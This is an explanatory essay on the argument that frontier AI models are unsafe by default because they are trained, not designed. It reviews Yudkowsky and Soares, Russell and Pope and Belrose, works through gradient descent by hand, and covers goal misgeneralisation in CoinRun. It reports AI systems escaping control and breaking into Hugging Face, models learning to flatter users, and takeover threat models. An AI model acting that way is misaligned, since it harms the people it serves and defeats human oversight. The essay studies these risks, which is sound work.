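# Are frontier AI systems unsafe by default? The argument from how they are trained

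## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, each of which can draft a contract, fix a program or discuss a medical symptom. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that today's frontier models are mostly very large neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers, the network multiplies them by other numbers through many layers, and software turns the result back into text.

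Those other numbers are the model's weights, which determine its output for each input. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta published in 2024, has over 400 billion of them. Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, describe the product of a training run as hundreds of gigabytes of numbers with no human-readable form. Companies obtain the weights by gradient descent, not by having engineers type them in. This procedure repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers a measured error. Most companies then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, people or programs score the attempts, and further adjustments make whatever led to high scores more likely.

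Engineers who build aircraft and reactors, by contrast, begin with a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do that is precise enough to check. They must then provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the system will behave as required. An authority that accepts the evidence grants certification, which is formal acceptance that a product meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. In many industries, engineers present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety-critical industries have relied on safety cases for decades, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use the broader term "assurance case" for the same structure of claims, argument and evidence.

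Some researchers and engineers argue that frontier models have no assurance of this kind, and that current methods of building them cannot provide it. They conclude that the models are unsafe by default.

### The argument in five steps

There is no agreed text of the argument. Its proponents come from different fields and some of them would reject each other's conclusions. Their shared reasoning runs roughly as follows:

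1. Training selects for measured performance, not for intended behaviour.
2. Good measured performance is compatible with many different behaviours in situations that nobody measured.
3. Neither testing nor inspection removes the doubt about which of those behaviours a model will show.
4. Makers of other dangerous technologies must remove that doubt before anyone uses the product.
5. Therefore frontier AI systems are unsafe by default.

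The first premise is that gradient descent works by improving a numerical score, such as how well the model predicts the next word of a text or how highly a rater marked an answer. A developer may want an honest assistant, but has to train it on a score like these. Janků and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from human ratings, a model is rewarded for what raters judge to be good, which can differ from what is good. For example, a persuasive wrong answer may score higher than a hesitant right one.

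To state the second premise exactly, let T be the set of inputs on which anyone has scored the model, and let f and g be two models with f(x) = g(x) for every x in T. The two models get identical scores, but they may do opposite things on an input outside T. This difference matters because in practice models are also used in situations unlike those in T. Researchers call it distribution shift when the situations in which a model is used differ from those it was trained or tested on.

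The third premise is that neither of the two obvious ways to find out whether one has f or g is enough. The first is to run more tests, which enlarges T but still leaves some inputs untested. The second is to look inside the model, either through interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, or through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input the proof covers. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that these systems are black boxes because their internals are "largely impossible to understand", even though anyone with access can examine them.

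The fourth premise shifts the subject from machine learning to regulation. The word "remove" is loose here, because no aircraft is free of all doubt, and its maker must only reduce the doubt to an agreed level before passengers board. The premise also assumes, though proponents do not always say so, that frontier models belong in the same class as aircraft, reactors and medicines, rather than with word processors.

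### Two readings of the conclusion

"Unsafe by default" can mean two things, and much of the public quarrel comes from running them together.

On the weak reading, "unsafe by default" means that nobody should treat a system as safe until there is positive evidence that it is. A new drug is unsafe in this sense, because a pharmacist can't sell it without such evidence, even though it may well be harmless. On the strong reading, the phrase means that a system is likely to cause serious harm unless something specific prevents it, like a lion loose in the street.

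Premises 1 to 4 lead fairly directly to the weak reading, provided that frontier models belong among the dangerous technologies. The strong reading needs more support, because it does not follow from nobody knowing whether a model is f or g that it is probably the harmful one. It needs two further premises: that training tends to produce harmful behaviour outside the measured situations, and that the model is capable enough for the harm to be serious. Proponents of the strong reading argue for both, mostly by discussing systems more powerful than the ones on sale.

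### "Grown, not crafted": the strong reading

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the phrase has become shorthand for the argument. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that AIs differ from handcrafted software and that many assumptions people make about human inventions don't hold for them.

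Their case depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page of the supplement, they grant that AI researchers write normal, readable code and know many tricks for getting capable models out of it. That code, they say, is the machinery that grows the AI. The AI itself is the mass of weights at the end, about which the same researchers know very little. So an engineer who hears that nobody understands AI may take offence, thinking of the growing process, while the critic means the thing grown. When developers demand a new ability, on this account, they get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer", one that adjusts a hundred billion numbers by trial and error. (Whether "trial and error" describes gradient descent correctly is a mathematical question, and a disputed one.)

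Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, gives a popular variant of the argument in *AI is found, not designed*. She describes training as a search through all possible settings of the weights and likens it to natural selection. Engineers craft the search, she writes, but not what it finds. She concludes that people do not know what the result can do, which is the weak reading of the argument.

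Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. In a line Lawfare quotes from their book, they write that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, with anything like current techniques and understanding. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the thesis as the claim that if superhuman AI is built, humans will by default lose control of it. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that human extinction is "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development.

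These claims are all about systems more capable than people. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) makes this restriction plainer by saying that the danger begins with AIs that can do novel science. It argues that work this hard requires a system to pursue goals, and that training on behaviour is too imprecise to fix which goals the system acquires. It also acknowledges that the AI systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable or goal-directed. A person can therefore hold the strong reading for a future superintelligence and only the weak one for a chatbot.

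### Giant birds and the burden of proof

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues mainly about the burden of proof. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) told a conference an invented history of aviation. In it, the Wright brothers flew in 1903, but people breeding larger and larger birds soon overtook them. Once wingspans reached 150 to 200 feet, the birds could carry passengers, and nearly all the investment went to the breeders. The breeders applied for certification to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA answered that in all the tests the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and that the breeders should return when they could prove the birds were safe. The breeders instead lobbied Congress and got rid of the regulations.

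Breeding stands for gradient descent, since both can produce performance without design. Russell is satirizing a complaint he attributes to AI companies, that a rule requiring high-confidence statements about safety would be impossible to meet and China would win. He replies that the rule is impossible to meet because of the technology the companies chose, and that this is their problem to solve. It is debatable whether breeding birds is a fair picture of AI development. The story also blurs the two readings. The birds eat the passengers in every test, so they are dangerous in the strong sense, but the regulator's demand for proof would still apply if they had behaved perfectly.

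In the same talk, Russell contrasts "making AI safe" with "making safe AI". He had used this slogan by December 2023, when a London Futurists podcast episode was titled *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. Making AI safe means taking a finished system whose workings are unknown and trying to remove the danger. He compares this to receiving an alien spaceship and having to render its contents harmless. Making safe AI means building the system so that its safety follows from how it is built. One candidate he offers is a machine that must serve people's interests while remaining uncertain what those interests are. Another is an AI whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a proof, so that it can report only true consequences of what people gave it. He admitted that none of this was ready to replace ChatGPT.

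Russell has consistently placed the burden of proof on developers. In his Senate statement, he argued that they should have to demonstrate safety rigorously before release, as with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Because "safe" is too vague to prove, he would start with proofs that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. He calls such proofs necessary but not sufficient. In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he rejected merely slowing down and called for a barrier that developers may pass only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties. He also cited a recent case in which OpenAI lost control of AI systems that broke into another company, Hugging Face.

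That is the weak reading, though Russell has reasons to suspect something worse. Companies train language models to imitate people, and people have goals. He argues that the simplest way for a model to imitate them is to contain something like their goals, so it may come to pursue those goals for itself. In his Senate statement, he calls further development towards human-level general AI, with current safety and understanding, "an unacceptable risk", but a risk can be unacceptable without being likely. In February 2026 he told the journalist Amitabh Sinha, in *'AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct'*, that a moratorium could be very short if someone developed safe general AI tomorrow. He then asked what chance of extinction anyone would tolerate, one in a million or one in a trillion. With a threshold that low, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop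 a release.

### No science, and no specification

Janků, Reddel, Roman Yampolskiy and Jason Hausenloy reach a similar conclusion through risk assessment. Their report for the International Center for Future Generations describes safe AI as an unsolved scientific problem, so regulators have no known safe design to require. They borrow a scheme from car electronics safety that rates a hazard by its severity, its likelihood and how far a user can control it. They judge that harm from advanced AI could be very severe, but they find no robust estimate of its likelihood and no standard measure of control. They do not claim that the harm is likely, so this too is the weak reading.

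They also argue that safety standards should depend on what a model can do, even if its owner deploys it only for something trivial. They note that no theatre would admit a visitor with a pencil that could turn into a gun. Standards usually depend on the context of use and are stricter for medical diagnosis than for spelling correction, but one model can do both jobs.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems and describe themselves as outsiders to AI, make the most limited claim. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they compare AI with the eight steps engineers follow to develop something like an autopilot, and find most of the steps hard to perform. Nobody knows in enough detail how a learned component works, so it is difficult to specify and verify. A general-purpose model also has no fixed use, so its hazards are difficult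 to list. Assessors have to fall back on black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these methods "deliver very low confidence".

Bloomfield and Rushby do not forecast a catastrophe. They think much of the discussion focuses too narrowly on existential threats, when merely mediocre AI could seriously damage society. They also think a system can earn assurance even if it contains a poorly understood model, because an engineer can add a guard, a separate and strongly assured component that checks what the model does while it runs.

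Other writers on assurance go further. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) says that the statistical foundation of language models "cannot support the hard assurances" of safety engineering. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports a related difficulty identified by aviation's own certification community. According to that community, the link from requirements to implementation in machine learning is statistical, so an inspector cannot trace a requirement to the part of the system that implements it. "Cannot" is a stronger claim than Bloomfield and Rushby's "currently difficult", and the difference matters for premise 3.

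### What critics dispute

Critics have attacked nearly every step, and not all of them are attacking the same argument:

- Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory, parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence.
- Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds that the book leaves some of its premises without a full explanation.
- Models have shown no inclination to take over, according to *Alignment will happen by default*, so good behaviour may be what training normally produces (a claim that the Hugging Face break-in makes harder to defend).
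- People will keep control of very capable AI far more easily than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, in the view of Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*.
- *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical form of certification for AI, which would bound the risk from a model without first explaining its insides.
- Some neural networks, including one that classifies runway signs, have already proved compatible with conventional aviation assurance up to the middle of its five criticality levels, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports, so training by itself does not rule assurance out.
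- Safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings, as Bloomfield and Rushby insist, which makes it doubtful that a model on its own can be either safe or unsafe.

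## Is training a neural network really trial and error?

Two descriptions of training as a random process are partly wrong. In his Senate statement, Russell describes it as quintillions of "small random adjustments" to a model's parameters, or weights. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes it as trial and error. Whether they are right matters because, if luck produced the weights, it would be hard to see how anyone could vouch for them. A model small enough to train by hand shows where the descriptions are wrong.

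### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts w·x for an input x. If w is 1, x is 2 and the right answer is 6, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. A common measure of error, or loss, is the square of that gap, here 16.

The gradient of the loss is its slope, meaning how fast the loss rises as w rises. For this model it equals 2x(wx − 6), which comes to 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent then applies one rule:

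new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

With a step size of 0.05, the new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The model now predicts 3.6, and the squared error has fallen from 16 to 5.76. Each further step moves w 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, the value at which the model predicts exactly 6.

This calculation involved no guessing. A trial-and-error learner would have nudged w at random, checked whether the error fell and kept the change if it did. That works tolerably well with one weight, because half of all small nudges reduce the error. But Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, and a random nudge to all of them is almost at right angles to the best direction. Its typical effect on the loss is about 1/640,000 of the effect of a gradient step of the same small length (one divided by the square root of the number of weights), and it is as likely to raise the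 loss as to lower it. An algorithm called backpropagation avoids this by working backwards from the error through the layers, computing the slope for every weight at once. This takes only a few times as much computation as making the prediction.

Chance does enter training elsewhere. Developers start from random weights and compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so a single step may be a poor one for the data as a whole. They also have to choose a step size, and they find workable ones largely by experiment. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the toy model would jump to w = 5.8, predict 11.6 and have an error of 31.36, almost twice what it started with.

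### From predicting text to passing tests

Developers of frontier models use this kind of update in several stages, which differ mainly in where the error or the score comes from.

Developers begin with pretraining on an enormous body of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 20 per cent after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 1.6. At 80 per cent it would be about 0.2. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the answers. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Russell compared the model to a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion links that developers adjust over 20 or 30 trillion words. He added that a system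 trained only this way behaves very badly and will give advice on making chemical weapons.

Fine-tuning on chosen examples comes next. People write or select conversations in which an assistant answers the way the developer wants, or they have another model write them. Developers then train the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss as before.

In reinforcement learning from judgments, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, so nobody has to write an example answer. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what the raters would prefer, and use its output as the score. Some developers also have an AI model do the rating, guided by written principles. Russell told CNN that the whole technique amounts to saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!".

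Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The score then does not depend on a rater's taste, but it covers only what the program can check, and code that passes every test may still be faulty. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant way of fine-tuning language models.

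### Where the model does try things

A set of tests has no slope. Code passes or fails, and nobody can differentiate the verdict with respect to the weights as one can differentiate a squared error. Policy-gradient methods get round this by sampling. ("Policy" is the technical word for the probabilities with which a model chooses what to do.) The model produces several answers to the same problem, which differ because software picks each token partly at random, and the checker scores them all. In its simplest form, the update for each answer is:

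new weights = old weights + step size × (score − average score) × gradient of the log-probability of that answer

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, so the update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares attempts within a group in this way, with some refinements. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights do not change. The model has to get an answer right before it can learn from that success, which is trial and error in the ordinary sense.

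Even so, the model tries out answers, not settings of its weights. Once an attempt has a score, backpropagation computes how every weight should change to make that attempt more or less likely. The score is imprecise because a solution may run to thousands of tokens, and the simplest version of the method gives them all the same credit. A mistaken step in an attempt that happened to end well becomes more likely along with the good steps, unless other attempts cancel this out.

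### What people choose

Developers shape training deliberately at many points. They choose and filter the text for pretraining, write the instructions for the raters and build the checkers. Some also publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers use such a document to write example conversations or to instruct the judges. A computer does not execute the document as it would a program, so the document affects the weights only as far as those examples and judgments reflect it.

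Nobody chooses the internal computation that a model uses to score well in training. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of flattery. A designer who could build an assistant by hand might make it aim to help the user and give praise only when that helped. They argue that training has instead produced something like an impulse to flatter, because users' approval is equally consistent with helping and flattering, and gradient descent tends to find whichever mechanism is easiest to reach. "Impulse" may be the wrong word for whatever is in the weights, but their general point does not depend on it. Unlike a programmer writing a sorting routine, a developer training a model decides only how to score its answers, not how it produces them.

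There is more trial and error in the engineers' work than in the training itself. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement that engineers learn their tricks from their own and one another's experiments. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* applies the phrase "black-box trial-and-error" to AI development, which is a fair description of the engineers' work. No theory specifies which mixture of data and rewards will produce a good assistant, so companies run experiments and keep what works.

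### Training by actual random adjustments

One method, evolution strategies, does fit Russell's phrase. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes it, the method makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to the weights of each, scores the copies, and shifts the original weights towards the noise that scored best, all without a gradient from backpropagation. The paper uses it to train a model to judge its own knowledge. The score compares two separate outputs, the model's answer to a question and its answer to a question about that answer, and according to the paper, standard backpropagation cannot handle this comparison.

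Qiu and colleagues report the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune every weight of language models with billions of weights, a scale most researchers had assumed the method could not handle. So the arithmetic about random nudges does not rule out using it to adjust a model that already works. Pretraining with evolution strategies is harder, because it needs large populations of altered copies, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds. The paper describes backpropagation as the typical method for both training and fine-tuning.

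*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) credits Qiu and colleagues with beating GRPO, but objects that they relied mostly on one dataset and did not thoroughly examine how the model changed during training. It finds that evolution strategies cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out abilities the model already had. One would expect this kind of damage from a less precise training method, though one paper doesn't settle the matter. "Random adjustments" is a good description of evolution strategies, but not of how developers normally train frontier models.

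### Evolution and breeding

Elmore avoids that mistake, since she describes gradient descent as estimating the local slope and following it. She calls natural selection "basically the same process", and the comparison has some mathematical support. Buckman writes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any inherited trait follows the gradient of fitness, so evolution behaves in the limit like gradient descent. He adds that backpropagation calculates the same update far more efficiently.

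Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the average direction of change, but differs in many other ways. Natural selection changes genes, and an animal then learns a great deal during its life that selection doesn't directly affect, whereas gradient descent changes the numbers that produce a model's answers. Selection also relies on a very coarse signal, the number of offspring an animal leaves, while pretraining computes a separate error for every token.

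In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputes one lesson that people draw from comparing training to evolution. Evolution built human minds, and human abilities then grew far faster than evolution could have increased them. Some writers infer that training will likewise build something inside an AI whose abilities grow faster than training could increase them. Pope argues more generally, in a comment on a post by Soares, that if details peculiar to evolution explain an outcome, nobody can infer the same outcome for machine learning, which lacks those details.

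Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the differences are large. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that even a second run of evolution from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly end differently, and that a process with a different optimiser and no genes is even less likely to match the first. They see this as a reason to doubt that training will produce human-like values. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects training to repeat human history, but the same differences also limit what we can infer from evolution. The human case shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce creatures that want other things, but not how likely gradient descent is to do so.

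Breeding, the comparison in Russell's story of the giant birds, is closer in one respect, because breeders choose what to select for. The website Human Progress points out that most dog breeds are meek and friendly because breeders ruthlessly removed aggressive animals, and that the exceptions reflect what other breeders wanted. Given that record, it is odd that Russell's birds eat the passengers in every test, since a sensible breeder would have bred from the ones that didn't. Breeders also have less control than developers, because they have to wait for a useful variation to appear, while developers can compute one with backpropagation.

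The comparison does support part of Russell's argument. Breeders can know that a dog does not bite without knowing what in its brain prevents it, and AI developers are in much the same position. Domestication can also fail. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, accepts that AIs could become a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. But that danger would come from losing control over which AIs get copied, whatever method had produced their weights.

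### "AI is easy to control"

*AI is easy to control* (2023), by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, makes the fullest argument that gradients give developers real control. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Their central comparison, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), is with bringing up children. Parents cannot observe or edit a child's synapses, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most children still turn out reasonably well. Anyone who could read and modify a whole brain could calculate the exact changes needed to produce a desired behaviour. Developers can do this with a neural network, which is why Pope and Belrose call AIs "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". They add that developers can repeat an experiment many times, resetting the AI's memory each time so that it cannot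 adapt.

Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, thinks the comparison overstates parents' influence. He thinks children become sociable largely because evolution gave them social drives, and that nobody knows how to write those drives down. His other objection doesn't depend on how gradients work. He argues that a method of control helps only if people use it, and he expects some people to build AIs that strongly want things of their own.

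In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Soares replies that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding" what goes on in them. He thinks access to the weights is a reason for hope, but one undermined by the slow pace of interpretability research. Pope replies below the post that Soares missed the point. He and Belrose meant that optimisation with access to the weights controls a system better than optimisation without it, even if the person doing the optimising has no idea how the system works.

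Pope's answer is mathematically right, because nobody needs to know what w stands for to compute a gradient of −16. But the argument from training depends on the claim that developers can steer a model without knowing how the result works, and Pope's answer does not challenge that claim. Byrnes suggests dropping both box metaphors and agreeing on two facts. The first is that developers can view every weight and activation (the intermediate numbers that a network computes) and run gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do even to a mouse. The second is that if a model reliably outputs "apple", it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why it doesn't output "banana". He thinks aircraft designers, by contrast, could fairly quickly explain why their aeroplane pitches left in unusually low air pressure. He does not believe either fact alone should make anyone optimistic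 or pessimistic.

Another dispute is about what training instils. Pope argues that human values are easy for a model to learn and to build into its decisions, so training will produce a well-meaning AI before one able to destroy civilisation. Soares replies that an AI will of course work out what people want, but that getting it to care is the hard part. Knowing the update rule doesn't settle this, because a model that cares about its users may receive the same score as one that only predicts what they will approve of.

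In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would make the plot less likely, because it could take apart the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance. Byrnes objects that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. But he guesses that brains edit desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, so his objection applies mainly to future AIs that learn as brains do. If the most powerful AIs turn out to learn that way, he wants Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay.

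The toy example shows a limit of the claim for models trained as they are now. Suppose the model has a second input, z, and a second weight, v, so that it predicts wx + vz. If z is 0 in every training example, the gradient for v, 2z(wx + vz − 6), is always 0, and v keeps its random starting value. That value affects the prediction as soon as someone enters a nonzero z. In large networks, the same weights serve many purposes, and developers commonly shrink all weights a little at each step, so unused machinery tends to disappear gradually, much as Pope and Belrose expect. But gradient descent does not tend to remove machinery that raises the training score and does something unwanted only on inputs absent from training.

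## Why can a model that behaves well in training behave differently later?

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. If the model then behaves worse with the same weights than it did in training, the cause must be what people are giving it to work on.

Distribution shift causes errors by making requests that the model handles badly, but that were rare in training, common in use. Suppose a model handles every request well except those of one kind, which it always gets wrong. Its error rate then equals that kind's share of the requests. If the share is one in 100,000 in training and one in 20 in use, the error rate rises from 0.001 per cent to 5 per cent. Gradient descent can do little to correct the fault during training, because examples that rare contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

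This explains why a model might fail in use. More worryingly, a model can also competently do something nobody wanted.

### A wrong score and a wrong rule

One possible cause is a misspecified score, such as ratings that reward persuasive answers over correct ones. A model trained on such a score can misbehave even on inputs like those it saw in training. Another is misgeneralisation, in which the score is correct but the model learns an unintended rule that scores as well as the intended one in training and leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

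Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that applying the original score to the unwanted behaviour helps to distinguish a misspecified score from misgeneralisation. The behaviour still scores high if the score was misspecified, but low if the model has misgeneralised. A developer can fix a misspecified score by writing a better one, but that does not help with misgeneralisation, because the score was already right.

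Misgeneralisation is hard to study by itself in commercial chatbots, because the score used in training may also be at fault. If that score is people's approval, for example, the flattery described in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* is mostly a fault in the score, even though it looks like misgeneralisation. The model has correctly learned to seek approval. A video game is a cleaner test because the experimenter can write a score that is exactly right.

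### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a simple platform game, in work that predates ChatGPT. The agent playing the game is a small neural network that takes the screen's pixels as input. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points and is worth 10. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels, for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin lay at the far right, against a wall.

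They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but the goal of getting the coin did not. Let R be the intended reward (get the coin) and R′ another reward (get to the right-hand end). In the training levels, the agent's behaviour is close to the best possible for both. In the new levels, it is still close to the best for R′, but no longer for R.

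An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident, so its success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

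"Run right" was only a guess about what the agent had learned, since "go to the wall" would fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The two components had learned different wrong rules, which is a reason to be careful about saying that the agent "had the goal" of running right. The phrase describes its behaviour well enough, but there may be no single goal stored inside.

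The CoinRun result also appeared in another of their games, where the agent scored only by opening chests and each chest used up a key. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found in maze games that such failures are not just incompetence, since agents that did badly at the intended goal could still pursue the substitute, even though nobody had ever rewarded them for it.

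### What happened when the coin moved in training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and more randomness helped further. It is surprising that so little was enough, because an agent that simply runs right would still have earned almost all the reward in training. On Armstrong and colleagues' figures, such an agent misses about 41 per cent of randomly placed coins, so with 2 per cent of levels randomised it would lose less than 1 per cent of its total reward. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level. The agent could then reach coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

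Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. Results improved when they widened the area in which the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

The fix also depends on knowing what to vary. The 100,000 original levels had different layouts and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent could succeed by learning either to get the coin or to go right. The researchers could separate these rules because they had thought of both. A developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to think of every rule that matters, or be lucky.

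Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tried to avoid this problem with the company's own algorithm. The algorithm used unscored images from the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, and a person chose between them. The agent then got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. They call this solving the CoinRun challenge, but that overstates the result, since the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method also required examples of the new situation beforehand, which developers often lack.

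### Same accuracy, different models

CoinRun's agents tended to go wrong in the same way from one training run to the next. An earlier paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), found that models can also go wrong in different ways from run to run. It defines a training process as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because many pairs of numbers solve it. So was the toy model with a second weight, v, that never affected the training error. Two copies trained from different random starting values would agree on every training example but disagree whenever z was not 0.

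D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in realistic systems. They trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models were equally accurate by the usual measure, but they performed differently on stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data that differed from the training data in a known way, or checked whether changing one irrelevant detail of an input changed the output. The models diverged in every application the researchers examined, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' records.

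The models differed from one another instead of all getting worse in the same way. A system for diagnosing skin lesions, which D'Amour and colleagues cite, shows a more familiar problem. It relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they suspected, so ink really did predict cancer in the training images, and any model that made full use of those images would share this fault. With underspecification, one of the equally accurate models may be sound, but the developer can't identify it by accuracy alone. A developer who found another way to identify it would not have to give up any accuracy.

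These were mostly specialised systems from before the age of chatbots. More recent experiments ask what happens when language models learn from ambiguous text.

### Language models and ambiguous text

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. "The boy has seen the dog that can swim" becomes "Has the boy seen the dog that can swim?" A learner could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The boy who can swim has seen the dog", where moving the first auxiliary produces an ungrammatical question. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied 79 language models trained on sentences that fit both rules. All 79 were perfect on sentences of that kind. On sentences that separated the rules, they fell into two groups, one following word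 order and the other following sentence structure.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) shows that training data can influence which solution a model learns, even when the data fits more than one. Its models were trained on sequences that follow an abstract rule, in which each token plays a certain role. In the most biased version of the data, a given token always played the same role, so a model could succeed by learning each token's role and ignoring the rule. The test then reversed the roles. Models trained on a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed, while those trained on larger vocabularies passed, even with fully biased data. Perhaps learning the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than learning one rule, though the test results alone don't establish that.

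Both experiments used models built for the purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came closer to the way companies make assistants. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about a specification for their behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described, because the fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values.

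### Does it matter how many wrong rules there are?

If many rules fit the training data and nearly all of them are unintended, it may seem likely that a model will learn an unintended one. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this argument. When a process picks something from a space that contains far more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. If the argument works, it provides much of the support the strong reading needs, because it shows that the model has probably learned a bad rule, not just that nobody knows which rule it has learned.

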